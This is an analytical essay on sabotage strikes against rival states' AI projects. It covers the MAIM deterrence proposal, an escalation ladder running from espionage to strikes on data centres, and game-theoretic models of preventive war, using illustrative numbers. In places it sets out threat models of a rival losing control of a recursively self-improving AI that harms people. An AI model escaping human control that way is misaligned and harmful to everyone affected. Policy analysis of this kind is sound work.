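# The cost and success probability of sabotage strikes in models of AI deterrence

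## The decision to strike a rival's AI project

A sabotage strike is any action that a state takes to disable or delay a rival's AI project, such as secretly hacking a training run or firing missiles at a data centre. International security analysts began to write seriously about such strikes in the mid-2020s, when it began to seem plausible that someone in the United States or China would soon build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most mental work at least as well as capable people. Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond any human, might follow quickly. By August 2026 the subject had reached ordinary policy advice. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, urged the US government to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

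Whether a strike is worthwhile depends mostly on its chance of success and its cost, including the risk of a wider war. Nobody knows either well, but simple arithmetic shows how they trade off and which disagreements about them matter.

### Why a state might fear a rival's project

One reason to strike a rival's AI project is the fear that much better AI might let the rival invent weapons that nobody else can match. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed mutual assured AI malfunction, a standoff in which states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. The paper distinguishes two degrees of military superiority. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could overpower its rivals while their nuclear arsenals stayed intact, for example by using a cyberweapon to wreck their infrastructure. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also neutralise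 the arsenals by finding submarines and mobile launchers and shooting down any remaining missiles.

A lead that large is usually called a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning that its holder could impose its will on every rival. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined it as advantages "sufficient to enable complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a definition that also requires the holder to be able to keep its position indefinitely. Duration matters because a lead that rivals can close in two years threatens them much less than one they can never close.

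It is far from clear that AI could deliver such an advantage. The holder would have to reduce the expected harm from nuclear retaliation to a level it found acceptable, and Patell and Guest point out that this requires several demanding technical conditions to hold at once. CNAS objects that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power, and might fail to do so. But Patell and Guest think a perceived threat could be enough to prompt an attack even if the advantage is technically impossible. Simulation exercises offer some support for this view. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of simulated AGI crises in which the participants who expected a first-mover advantage were the ones who wanted a more aggressive response.

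The other fear is that the rival loses control of what it builds. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace, copied 10,000 times, with each generation designing the next. Even if this sped research up only tenfold, a decade of progress would fit into a year. They think loss of control would be the default result of running such a process as fast as possible. Even an AI that isn't hostile could do enormous harm as a by-product of some other goal, for instance by consuming resources that people need, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung explain in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026).

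A state might sabotage a rival's AI project because it fears being dominated or because it fears the rival will lose control of its AI, as Barnett and Scher (2025) observe in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. A believable promise not to dominate would help with the first fear but not the second, since a sincere rival could still lose control. Barnett and Scher add that two states could settle their military rivalry and still rush toward superintelligence for the money.

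### Racing, tolerating, joining and striking

A state in this position has roughly four options. It can *race* by speeding up its own AI development to arrive first, or at least not late. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, recommended this in 2024 when it called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. RAND, an American research organisation, has modelled the choice mathematically as a trade-off between the perceived benefits of moving first and the perceived risks of accelerating. Racing responds to the fear of domination but is a poor response to the fear of lost control, because it adds a second hurried project to the first.

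A state can *tolerate* the rival's project and try to limit the harm. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop counters to AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or restrict its pace.

A state can *join* its rival in a single frontier project, sharing ownership, governance or benefits. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, and compare it to the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. They note that policymakers have shown less interest in such a joint project than in a national one. The appeal of joining depends a lot on what kind of game the states are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever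 the other does. But Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it expects the other to do the same.

A state can also strike a rival's AI project. This would normally be a *preventive strike*, an attack made now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when no attack by the rival is imminent. A *pre-emptive strike* is made when the rival seems about to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

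A state might also hope that the threat of a strike will be enough to deter its rival. *Beyond deterrence* (2023) traces the standard distinction between *deterrence by punishment* and *deterrence by denial* to the political scientist Glenn Snyder. Punishment threatens harm that outweighs the gains from an act even if the act succeeds, while denial makes the act likely to fail. A threat to wreck a rival's training run is mainly denial, since the rival would spend the money and get no superintelligence. A threat to answer the same project with crippling sanctions or attacks on other targets would be punishment.

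The categories leak into each other. *Deterrence through Inflicting Costs* argues that costs play a significant part in denial as well, and a bombed data centre is a good example: the project has failed, and its owner has also lost a very expensive building. The distinction is still useful, because the two threats need different things to be true. Punishment can work at fairly low odds if the harm is big enough. In the bare model of *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026), an aggressor with a possible gain B and a possible cost C attacks only if the chance of a response is below B/(B + C), so when the cost is four times the gain, a 20% chance of response is enough to deter. Denial has less of this leverage. A threat of sabotage that would probably not stop the project is not much of a denial threat, however angry the state making it. (How the developer itself should weigh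 all this is a separate problem.)

### When a strike pays

Suppose the threatened state leaves the rival's project alone. The project succeeds with probability *q*, where success means reaching the outcome the state fears, whether that is a dominant rival or an AI that nobody controls. If the project succeeds, the state loses *L*, so its expected loss from doing nothing is *qL*.

Now suppose it strikes. It pays the strike cost *c*, which is everything it expects to lose by striking, including retaliation and the risk of wider war. The strike works with success probability *p*, where "works" means that it stops the project or delays it long enough to matter to the attacker. With probability 1 − *p* the strike fails, and the state faces the same expected loss *qL* as before. Its total expected loss is

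*c* + (1 − *p*) × *qL*.

Striking beats doing nothing when this total is smaller than *qL*, which simplifies to

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

So the strike pays only if its success probability exceeds the threshold *c*/(*qL*).

If *q* = 0.5 and *L* = 100, the expected loss from doing nothing is 50. If *c* = 10, the threshold is 0.2, so a strike with a one-in-four chance of working is worth attempting. If *c* = 40, the threshold is 0.8. Above *c* = 50, even a strike that is certain to work is not worthwhile, because *c* exceeds the expected loss from doing nothing. These numbers are illustrative, and the units are arbitrary. Doubling both *L* and *c* changes nothing, so a government has to judge how many times worse the feared outcome would be than the consequences of striking.

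Doubt about the project also raises the threshold. With *q* = 0.2 and the same *L*, the expected loss from doing nothing is only 20, so a strike with *c* = 10 needs a success probability above 0.5. This is one reason beliefs about AI matter as much as beliefs about weapons. According to the newsletter Import AI's account of RAND's analysis, preventive attack is most likely when leaders expect a decisive and lasting first-mover advantage, which corresponds to a large *L*.

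The strike cost *c* is an average that may obscure a small chance of catastrophe. Suppose a strike costs 5 in diplomatic and economic damage and carries a 1% chance of a war that would cost 500. Then *c* = 10. If the chance of war is 7% instead, *c* = 40, and the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.8. It is hard to believe that any intelligence agency could tell a 1% risk of war from a 7% one in advance.

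This averaging, like the rest of the arithmetic here, assumes that payoffs are linear, so a 1% chance of losing 500 counts as much as a certain loss of 5. Governments may not weigh risks that way. Patell and Guest suggest that a state that feared for its survival might consider the risk of nuclear war worth taking. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless activity, though they add that the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

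The formula also applies the full cost *c* whether or not the strike works. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) instead uses a condition for a nuclear first strike in which the attacker bears an upfront cost either way but suffers the disaster only if the strike fails. With a stake of 50, an upfront cost of 10 and a disaster of 40, a strike under that rule needs a success probability of about 0.56 to break even. If the attacker suffered the disaster in every case, *c* would be 50 and even a strike certain to succeed would only break even. Counting the disaster only when the strike fails makes sense for a nuclear first strike, where success means that the victim has nothing left to retaliate with. It fits an attack on data centres badly, because the victim still has all its missiles and a successful strike may well make it angrier than a failed one.

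The basic condition compares striking only with leaving the project alone, but a state may have a better option. If a joint project, or a faster programme of its own, would cut the state's expected loss from 50 to 30, then a strike with *c* = 10 has to bring the total expected loss, including *c*, below 30, and the success probability it needs rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The condition also applies whether the attacker is ahead or behind. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, think a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI is relatively more likely than a war to prevent one, though they judge the probability of war low in absolute terms.

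### What "feasible" can mean

People who disagree about whether sabotage is feasible often have different requirements in mind. The attacker has to detect the project in time, the strike has to work, and the attacker has to be able to tolerate the consequences. A state could meet any one of these requirements and fail to meet another.

The detection probability *d* is the chance that a state recognises a threatening project while a strike can still stop it. Once the state has seen the project, *d* no longer affects the decision, and the condition above applies unchanged. Before that, the value of being able to strike is the expected gain from a strike multiplied by *d*. With *p* = 0.8 and *c* = 10, a strike improves the state's position by 30. If the state would spot only half of such projects in time, the ability to strike is worth 15. Barnett and Scher's version of the requirement is that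 rivals must both detect and respond faster than a country's "breakout time", the time it needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI.

The probability that a strike works is *p*, and the cost of what follows is *c*. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that states would attack, and these affect different terms. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which lowers the *q* and the *L* they act on. Cyberattacks may not work, which lowers *p*. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, which raises *c*. Refuting the claim about cyberattacks therefore does not answer the claim about nuclear weapons.

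The probability of success *p* and the cost *c* are not independent, because a state chooses among methods, and the gentler ones tend to be less reliable. Suppose a covert operation has *p* = 0.3 and *c* = 5, and a missile strike has *p* = 0.9 and *c* = 40. With *qL* = 50, the covert operation improves the attacker's position by 10 and the missile strike by 5, so the attacker prefers the covert operation even though it will probably fail. If the developer then hardens its project until the covert operation works only one time in twenty, only the missile strike still improves the attacker's position. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) worry in *Against Racing to AGI* that if frontier projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other covert sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of ballistic attack alone, which they consider dangerously unstable.

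## The 2025 proposal of mutual assured AI malfunction

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published the best-known case for deterring AI projects with sabotage, which they revised that April. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the AI data company Scale AI at the time. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is the part of their strategy about deterring other states. The other parts cover keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and competing with other states economically and militarily.

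Hendrycks explained the timing of the proposal in a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). He said that AI was improving quickly at software engineering and science and that China had nearly caught up with the United States, so it no longer looked safe to rely on building superintelligence first and then dictating terms to everyone else.

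### Why expecting sabotage should deter a project

The argument begins with the claim, in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, that superintelligence would endanger its builder's rivals whether the builder kept control of it and dominated them or lost control of it. The rivals can share this fear without agreeing on which outcome is more likely. Better safety methods don't reassure them much, because these methods make lost control less likely but domination more likely, so *q*, the chance of an outcome the rivals fear, stays about the same.

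Promises don't reassure rivals much either. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Rivals also couldn't safely wait and see. Hendrycks and Khoja worry most about an "intelligence recursion", their name for the fully automated AI research described earlier. The analysts Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney had objected that the United States and China were probably only months apart, which makes a decisive lead hard to get. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one.

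Hendrycks and Khoja think governments would see all this in time to act, because intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, even when the stakes are low. This is a persuasive argument that governments would prepare for a strike, but it is less persuasive about the strike itself, because a political leader would have to order it and might not believe in superintelligence.

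The developer, finally, has to anticipate the strike and decide that the project isn't worth starting. Suppose its government values superintelligence at 100, gives an undisturbed project a 50% chance of producing it, and would have to spend 20. The project is then worth 50 − 20 = 30. Now suppose a rival would notice it in time with probability *d* = 0.9, would certainly strike if it noticed, and would succeed with probability *p* = 0.8. The project escapes sabotage with probability 1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 0.28, so its expected prize falls to 14, which is less than the 20 it costs. If *d* is only 0.5, the project escapes 60% of the time, the expected prize is 30, and the government goes ahead. (These numbers are made up, like those in the previous section.)

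The conclusion depends on how much the developer gives up by trying. If it gives up 5 instead of 20, an expected prize of 14 still makes the project worth pursuing. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND made an objection of this kind. They argued that a state that halts its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would pursue dominance whatever the consequences, but they argue that the threat of sabotage is useful even against a state that does. Protecting the project would take resources away from research. If rivals tie their threats to especially dangerous methods, such as a recursion, the developer has a reason to choose safer ones. And a state that fortifies its project and refuses to negotiate gives its rivals good evidence of what it intends.

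That is a more modest claim than full deterrence. *Against racing to AGI*, which was not written by MAIM's proponents, similarly argues that deterrence might hold back the most advanced systems for a while but would not plausibly halt AI progress permanently. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves hope for "some years".

### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues describe five increasingly hostile levels of action. The first is espionage to find out what the rival is building and where. The second is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers make the project perform badly and its owner may not know why. The third is an overt cyberattack, which disrupts the project in a way the victim will notice. The fourth is physical strikes on data centres, and the fifth is broader hostilities, in which a state threatens or attacks targets unrelated to AI.

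Espionage doesn't stop a project by itself, but it raises *d*. Covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks and strikes on data centres work mostly as deterrence by denial. MAIM is mainly a threat to make projects fail, but the prospect of broader hostilities adds deterrence by punishment. Hendrycks and colleagues expect physical strikes to be unnecessary, and Hendrycks called them "pretty needless" in the interview with Frazier and colleagues.

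Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to use the ladder of escalating interventions to show that they are increasingly alarmed and willing to go further. This is in tension with their claim that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage. They are right that anonymous sabotage can deter, since a developer that expects its training runs to fail has less reason to pay for them. But a developer that mistakes sabotage for an ordinary bug receives no warning, and will probably fix the fault and try again. To send a warning, a state has to give up some of the secrecy that kept the cost of sabotage low.

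### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. MAD's threat of retaliation requires weapons that survive the first attack and an attacker that the victim can identify. MAIM instead threatens to disable a project before it finishes, and is meant to deter states from building something rather than from attacking. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and object that critics keep judging it by the standards of retaliation. The critics' reading has some basis in the opinion piece that launched the proposal, because TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* warned that a destabilising project "will provoke retaliation".

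The threat has to come early because there may be no second chance. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* contrasts the two cases formally. Rearranged, its condition for a nuclear first strike gives the smallest prize worth attacking for, where *I* is the upfront cost, *D* the disaster that follows a failed strike and π the chance of destroying the rival's arsenal:

(*I* + (1 − π) × *D*) / π.

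With *I* = 10 and *D* = 40, an attacker with a 10% chance of success would need a prize of 460, and the required prize grows without limit as π approaches zero. A secure arsenal therefore makes waiting safe. In the model's AGI race, a leader that succeeds and keeps control of its AI dominates the other side completely, so the other side cannot retaliate. If the leader fails to control its AI, both sides suffer the catastrophe.

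A MAIM threat therefore expires, because a plan to sabotage a training run is worthless once the resulting AI is protecting its owner. A submarine that survives a nuclear attack can still fire a week later. This makes *d* far more important than in the nuclear case, where a state needs little espionage to learn that an attack has destroyed its cities.

Both arrangements rely on vulnerability. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, because a side that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI powers to leave their data centres similarly open to sabotage.

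### What the proposal assumes about success, cost and detection

Hendrycks and colleagues give no probabilities, but their claims imply a high *p*, a low *c* and a high *d*.

Hendrycks and Khoja believe that the success probability *p* is high mainly because there are so many ways to interfere with a frontier project. They list huge data centres that are hard to hide, lax security at most AI companies as of 2025, and a chip supply chain that powerful states could block for months or years. If an attacker has three independent methods, each with a 40% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. Assuming independence favours the attacker, though, since a developer that discovers one attempt will start looking for the others.

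A developer might try to lower *p* by burying its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that building underground would take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. The site would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers, and rivals could sabotage it during the years of construction. Hendrycks also told Frazier and colleagues that securing AI companies against a superpower's spies would take many years and make the companies less competitive.

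The argument that *c* is low relies on covert and cyber operations, some of which leave few visible signs. Hendrycks and colleagues think such operations could badly disrupt a project with "minimal diplomatic fallout". That may be true if an operation stays hidden or looks minor, but *c* also includes the risk of a wider war, and Rehman and colleagues warn that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too soon.

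As for *d*, Hendrycks doubts that anyone could hide a project on this scale. In the interview, he said that satellites would see a trillion-dollar data centre in the desert and that people would notice if several hundred leading researchers disappeared. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* disputes that rivals could see enough.

The high *p* and the low *c* need to belong to the same method. A state with a missile that would certainly destroy a data centre and a hack that would certainly cause no diplomatic trouble still doesn't have a single strike with both properties. The proposal therefore depends on cyber operations being good enough on their own, which is probably its most questionable assumption.

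### How the recommendations change the numbers

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend several measures to stabilise the standoff. The most direct is for states to improve their cyber capabilities, which raises *p* for methods with a low *c*. An understanding that nobody will fortify data centres keeps *p* from falling. It should also calm suspicions, because even a rumour of fortification might convince a rival that it must strike soon or lose the chance.

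*Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends building data centres far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos. A strike would then kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war, so *c* falls. This makes striking more attractive, as the proposal intends, but it can also lead the attacker to choose missiles over covert sabotage. In the previous section's example, with *qL* = 50, the attacker preferred a covert operation, which gained it 10, to a missile strike, which gained it 5. If remote siting cuts the cost of the missile strike from 40 to 25, its gain rises to 20 and the attacker prefers missiles. With better cyber capabilities, a covert operation with *p* = 0.8 and *c* = 10 would gain 30, and the attacker would prefer it again. Remote siting is therefore a safer recommendation if cyber sabotage already works well.

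A clear escalation ladder lowers *c* by making the victim less likely to mistake limited sabotage for the start of a general attack. The ladder needs some agreement on red lines, meaning the acts or levels of capability that should trigger a strike. Hendrycks and Khoja propose intelligence recursion as one red line. They think "AGI" is too vague to be one, but that a red line doesn't have to be exact. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test that threshold even though it is imprecise.

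Inspections raise *d*, since a state no longer depends on its spies alone. They also improve its estimate of *q*, which may prevent a strike on a data centre that only runs consumer chatbots. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could eventually inspect a facility and report whether it was following the rules, without revealing its secrets. They compare mutual inspection to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory.

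Joint off-switches would change *p* and *c* the most. If rivals could shut down a dangerous project through a mechanism that its owner had accepted in advance, *p* would be close to 1 and *c* close to 0, and no attack would be needed. The owner would also have to be unable to disconnect the switch, and it would be hard to persuade a government that thinks it is winning to accept that.

### A forecast and a recommendation

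Hendrycks and colleagues claim that states are in this standoff and that they should maintain it. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* emphasises the first claim, treating the argument largely as a forecast of what frightened great powers will do. AI Frontiers emphasises the second, presenting the argument as a framework to fill a gap left by MAD.

Accounts of the proposal differ on whether MAIM already exists. According to the paper's abstract, MAIM "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers, but according to the paper's answers to common questions, such a regime only "may soon exist". In TIME's piece, it is expected to become the default as states recognize the possibility. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks said that he was describing "where the world might be at later" and that he didn't think China was paying attention to the idea yet.

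AI projects may already be vulnerable to sabotage, which requires only weak defences and capable attackers. Deterrence also requires the developer to believe that somebody would attack. If China hadn't thought of the idea in March 2025, American projects may have been exposed to Chinese sabotage, but fear of it can't have restrained them. A comment under the Center for AI Safety's newsletter credits the writer Robert Wright with the related point that, on current projections, a rational adversary should already have started sabotaging American projects. No such campaign is publicly known, though a successful covert one might have stayed secret.

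American preparations were still at an early stage in the autumn of 2026. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that an Obama-era national security adviser was calling on the United States to begin preparing drills in response to China's AI development. This suggests that interest in the threat was growing but that a standoff was not yet established.

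The normative claim is independent of the forecast. Someone could agree that states will threaten each other's projects and still think they should get out of that situation as fast as possible. Hendrycks and colleagues say they aren't calling for attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the danger comes from building superintelligence, so states would be tempted to strike with or without a doctrine, and that a doctrine makes a premature strike less likely. This reply is fair if the recommendations mostly reduce misunderstanding, but weaker where they make sabotage easier, since some states that acquire better tools for a strike may use them.

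### Against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence

For the same reason, Hendrycks and colleagues oppose the crash programme that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission had recommended. They imagine a guarded desert compound full of AI chips and leading researchers, openly trying to reach superintelligence first. Satellites would easily find it. The plan works only if rivals do not try to stop it, and China would not accept either taking orders from a United States that had superintelligence or the United States losing control of it.

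Such a project would make nearly every number worse for the country running it. A declared national effort raises rivals' estimates of *q*, and probably of *L* too, because its stated purpose is dominance. With the previous section's numbers, a rise in *q* from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers the success probability needed to justify a strike from 0.5 to 0.2. A single conspicuous site also raises *d* and lets saboteurs concentrate on one place. The project would also have trouble with staffing. Hendrycks estimated in the interview that Chinese nationals made up a double-digit percentage of the top researchers at the leading American companies, and excluding them would hurt the project badly.

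Hendrycks and colleagues argue against one state seeking a monopoly, but they don't suggest that the United States should stop developing AI. Hendrycks thinks the superpowers should keep competing in robotics, chips and drones.

*Superintelligence Strategy* says little about an international consortium. It briefly mentions a "CERN for AI" as a variant of the strategy of concentrating advanced AI in one project, but doesn't work out who would own it or what would stop a member from seizing it. It does leave room for a similar arrangement later, in which superintelligence would be developed slowly under multilateral supervision, with little tolerance for risk and an agreed division of the benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence has to come first, because wary governments won't accept limits on their own projects unless they can detect a rival's cheating and stop it.

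## Formal models of striking, racing and holding back

Political scientists studied the risk that stronger states will break their promises long before AI became a concern. They call this a commitment problem and use it to explain why two states might fight a preventive war even when each knows exactly how strong the other is and what it wants.

### Why a coming shift in power can cause war

War is destructive, so there should always be some settlement that leaves both sides better off than fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives two main reasons why rational states may still fail to settle. They may bluff about their strength or resolve in the hope of a better deal. Even if they know everything relevant, they may be unable to rely on a settlement because no higher authority will enforce it.

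In Fearon's model of preventive war, a rising state and a declining state divide something valuable every year, but their settlements can't be enforced. The rising state demands a share, and the declining state either accepts or goes to war. The winner of a war decides the division from then on. Both states know that the rising state's chance of winning a war will soon increase.

Suppose a prize is worth 1 a year and next year's payoff counts 90% as much as this year's, so owning the whole prize forever is worth 10. A rising state and a declining state currently have even odds in a war, which would cost the declining state 1, so fighting now is worth 5 − 1 = 4 to the declining state. If the rising state's chance of winning goes up to 80% next year, it will then demand 0.9 of the prize every year, the most the declining state would accept rather than fight. Even if the rising state gives up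 the whole prize this year, peace is worth only 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 to the declining state, so it attacks. If the rising state's chance goes up to only 55%, it will later demand 0.65 a year. Peace is then worth at most 1 + 3.15 = 4.15 to the declining state, slightly more than fighting, so it can accept peace.

In general, the declining state attacks if

*δw*₂ − *w*₁ > *C*(1 − *δ*)²,

where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the rising state's chances of winning before and after the shift, *δ* is the weight on next year's payoff (0.9 in the example), and *C* is the declining state's cost of war.

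The declining state in this model fears the peace it will have to accept, not a later attack by its rival. The rising state would like to promise moderation, but both sides can see that it will have no reason to keep the promise once it is strong. Fearon cites the historian A.J.P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But Fearon is more cautious about 1914. He thinks fear of Russia's growth made Germany more willing to risk war but didn't cause the war by itself.

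In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) derives a simpler condition for states that care about the future almost as much as the present. If war destroys a fraction *f* of what is at stake, and the rising state's chance of winning is about to increase by *Δ*, the declining state prefers to fight when

*Δ*(1 − *f*) > *f*.

If war destroys 10% of the value, a shift of just over 11 percentage points is enough to cause it. If it destroys 30%, the shift has to be about 43 points. If it destroys half or more, no shift is large enough, because a probability can't rise by more than 100 points. On these assumptions, a full nuclear war is never worth starting for preventive reasons, but an attack that destroys little might be worthwhile even against a modest shift. Applying this to AI requires care, because war in Powell's model settles the dispute permanently, while sabotage may only delay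 a project. The model is also about dividing a prize, so it leaves out the fear that a rival will lose control of its AI and harm everyone.

Powell argues that the indivisibility of a prize doesn't explain why states fight over it. Two states could instead hold a lottery that gave each the same chance of getting the prize as a war would, and avoid the losses from fighting. But the loser might refuse to accept the result, which is again a commitment problem. By this argument, the fact that world domination can't be shared would not be enough to explain a war over superintelligence.

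*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument and claims that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. Fearon doubts that the shift in power would be so large. In an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AGI will provide neither a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power nor a perfect defence against its missiles. An attacker couldn't test such a complicated operation in the real world, and the defender could respond with decoys, random movements and other ways of delivering its weapons. If he is right, *Δ* is small between nuclear powers. But leaders act on the shift they expect, so his argument would prevent a war only if they believed it.

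The declining state may also be unsure whether the rising state wants to exploit it at all. In *Hedging for Better Bets*, the declining state adopts limited containment, so a hostile rising state gains less by pretending to be friendly. Friendly behaviour then becomes good evidence of friendly aims, and can dissuade the declining state from attacking even when the power shift is large. In this model, preventive war is rational only when the declining state knows that their goals conflict. This result is encouraging, but it addresses only the fear of domination.

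### When states choose to become stronger

In Fearon's example, the rising state becomes stronger without choosing to. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid power shifts result from military investments, which a state can decide not to make. An AI project is also a choice, so their model probably fits it better than Fearon's does.

In the model, a state invests only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost. The investment takes time to improve the state's military position, and its rival can attack in the meantime. If the shift in power would be small compared with the cost of war, an attack isn't worthwhile and the investment goes ahead. If the shift would be large and the rival can see the investment, the threat of preventive war is credible, so the state doesn't invest and there is peace.

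But if a state can hide its investment in a weapon, it may hope to present its rival with a finished one, and a rival that knows this may attack without conclusive evidence that a programme exists. In a reply on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, David Lake lists three conditions that favour preventive war in the model: low costs of war, uncertainty about the target's programme and an effective attack. Lake was arguing with Debs and Monteiro about the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

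### A game with three outcomes

A smaller game shows how the success probability *p* and the strike cost *c* affect a developer's decision. The developer chooses whether to build, and its rival sees the choice and decides whether to strike. Building costs the developer *k*, and it gains *G* if the project succeeds. A strike does the developer additional harm *h*. The project's chance of success *q* and the rival's loss *L* are defined as in the basic condition for a strike.

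To solve the game, start with the rival's decision. As before, it strikes a project if *p* × *q* × *L* > *c*. The developer can work this out too. If it expects no strike, building is worth *qG* − *k*. If it expects one, building is worth

(1 − *p*) × *q* × *G* − *k* − *h*.

Let *q* = 0.5, *L* = *G* = 100, *c* = 10 and *k* = *h* = 5. The rival strikes when *p* is above 10/50 = 0.2. A developer that expects a strike still builds if 50(1 − *p*) is greater than 10, which means *p* is below 0.8. So the developer races unopposed when *p* is below 0.2, builds and suffers a strike when *p* is between 0.2 and 0.8, and gives up the project when *p* is above 0.8.

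| Success probability | What happens | Developer's payoff | Rival's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | The developer builds and the rival leaves it alone | 45 | −50 | −5 |
| 0.5 | The developer builds and the rival strikes | 15 | −35 | −20 |
| 0.9 | The developer does not build | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising *p* can therefore cause strikes before *p* is high enough to prevent them. If a government improves its sabotage capability from 0.1 to 0.5, a strike becomes likely enough to succeed that the government will launch one, but not likely enough to deter the developer from trying. The government's payoff rises from −50 to −35, so it has an incentive to make the improvement. But the two states together are worse off, because the project, the attack and the damage now all reduce their combined payoff.

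This complicates Hendrycks and colleagues' recommendation that states improve their cyber capabilities. The advice works if the improvement raises *p* above 0.8, but it backfires if the improvement stops partway. In this game, the rival's ability to see the project isn't enough to keep the peace, because the developer may reasonably gamble that the strike will fail.

The developer has a similar incentive to cause trouble. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, sorts ways of averting an attack into protecting the project, threatening retaliation and reassuring the rival. In the game, protection lowers *p*, retaliation raises *c*, and reassurance lowers *L*. A developer facing *p* = 0.9 gets nothing. If it could harden its project until *p* = 0.5, it would suffer a strike but expect to gain 15, and it might well choose this if hardening were cheap. Reassurance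 is much better for both sides if the rival believes it. Once *L* is below 20, a strike with *c* = 10 isn't worthwhile even if it is certain to work.

Why don't the states just make a deal? When *p* = 0.5, the rival could pay the developer 20 not to build. The developer would get 20 instead of 15, and the rival would lose 20 instead of 35. But the developer could take the money and build later, and the rival could stop paying once the developer had dismantled its data centres. This is Fearon's commitment problem again. (Sharing the project's benefits is one possible way around it.)

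The high-*p* outcome also depends on the rival seeing the developer's choice. With *p* = 1, the threat of a strike would completely deter a visible project. Suppose instead that the rival can't see anything, and that a strike costs *c* and does harm *h* even if there is no project. Then neither side can settle on one action. If the developer never built, the rival wouldn't strike, so building would be safe, but if the developer always built, the rival would always strike, making building pointless.

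Both sides end up acting unpredictably. The developer builds 20% of the time, so the expected benefit of a strike is 0.2 × 50 = 10, equal to its cost. The rival strikes 90% of the time, so the expected prize from building is 0.1 × 50 = 5, equal to the cost of building. The harm *h* doesn't affect the developer's decision because a strike inflicts it whether or not the developer has built. Four out of five strikes hit a developer that has built nothing. This is an extreme case, since real governments have some intelligence about their rivals, but it illustrates Debs and Monteiro's point that a rival may attack without good evidence. It also fits Sarah Kreps's argument, in the same volume as Mueller's, that the main danger is a long period in which states don't know how far their rivals have got.

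### Mutual sabotage

In the two-step game, a player threatens sabotage in response to a project. In the simplest model in Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), sabotage is instead a general policy, and the players are the United States and China. Economic growth is highest when both cooperate, but Root shows that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium when they play only once.

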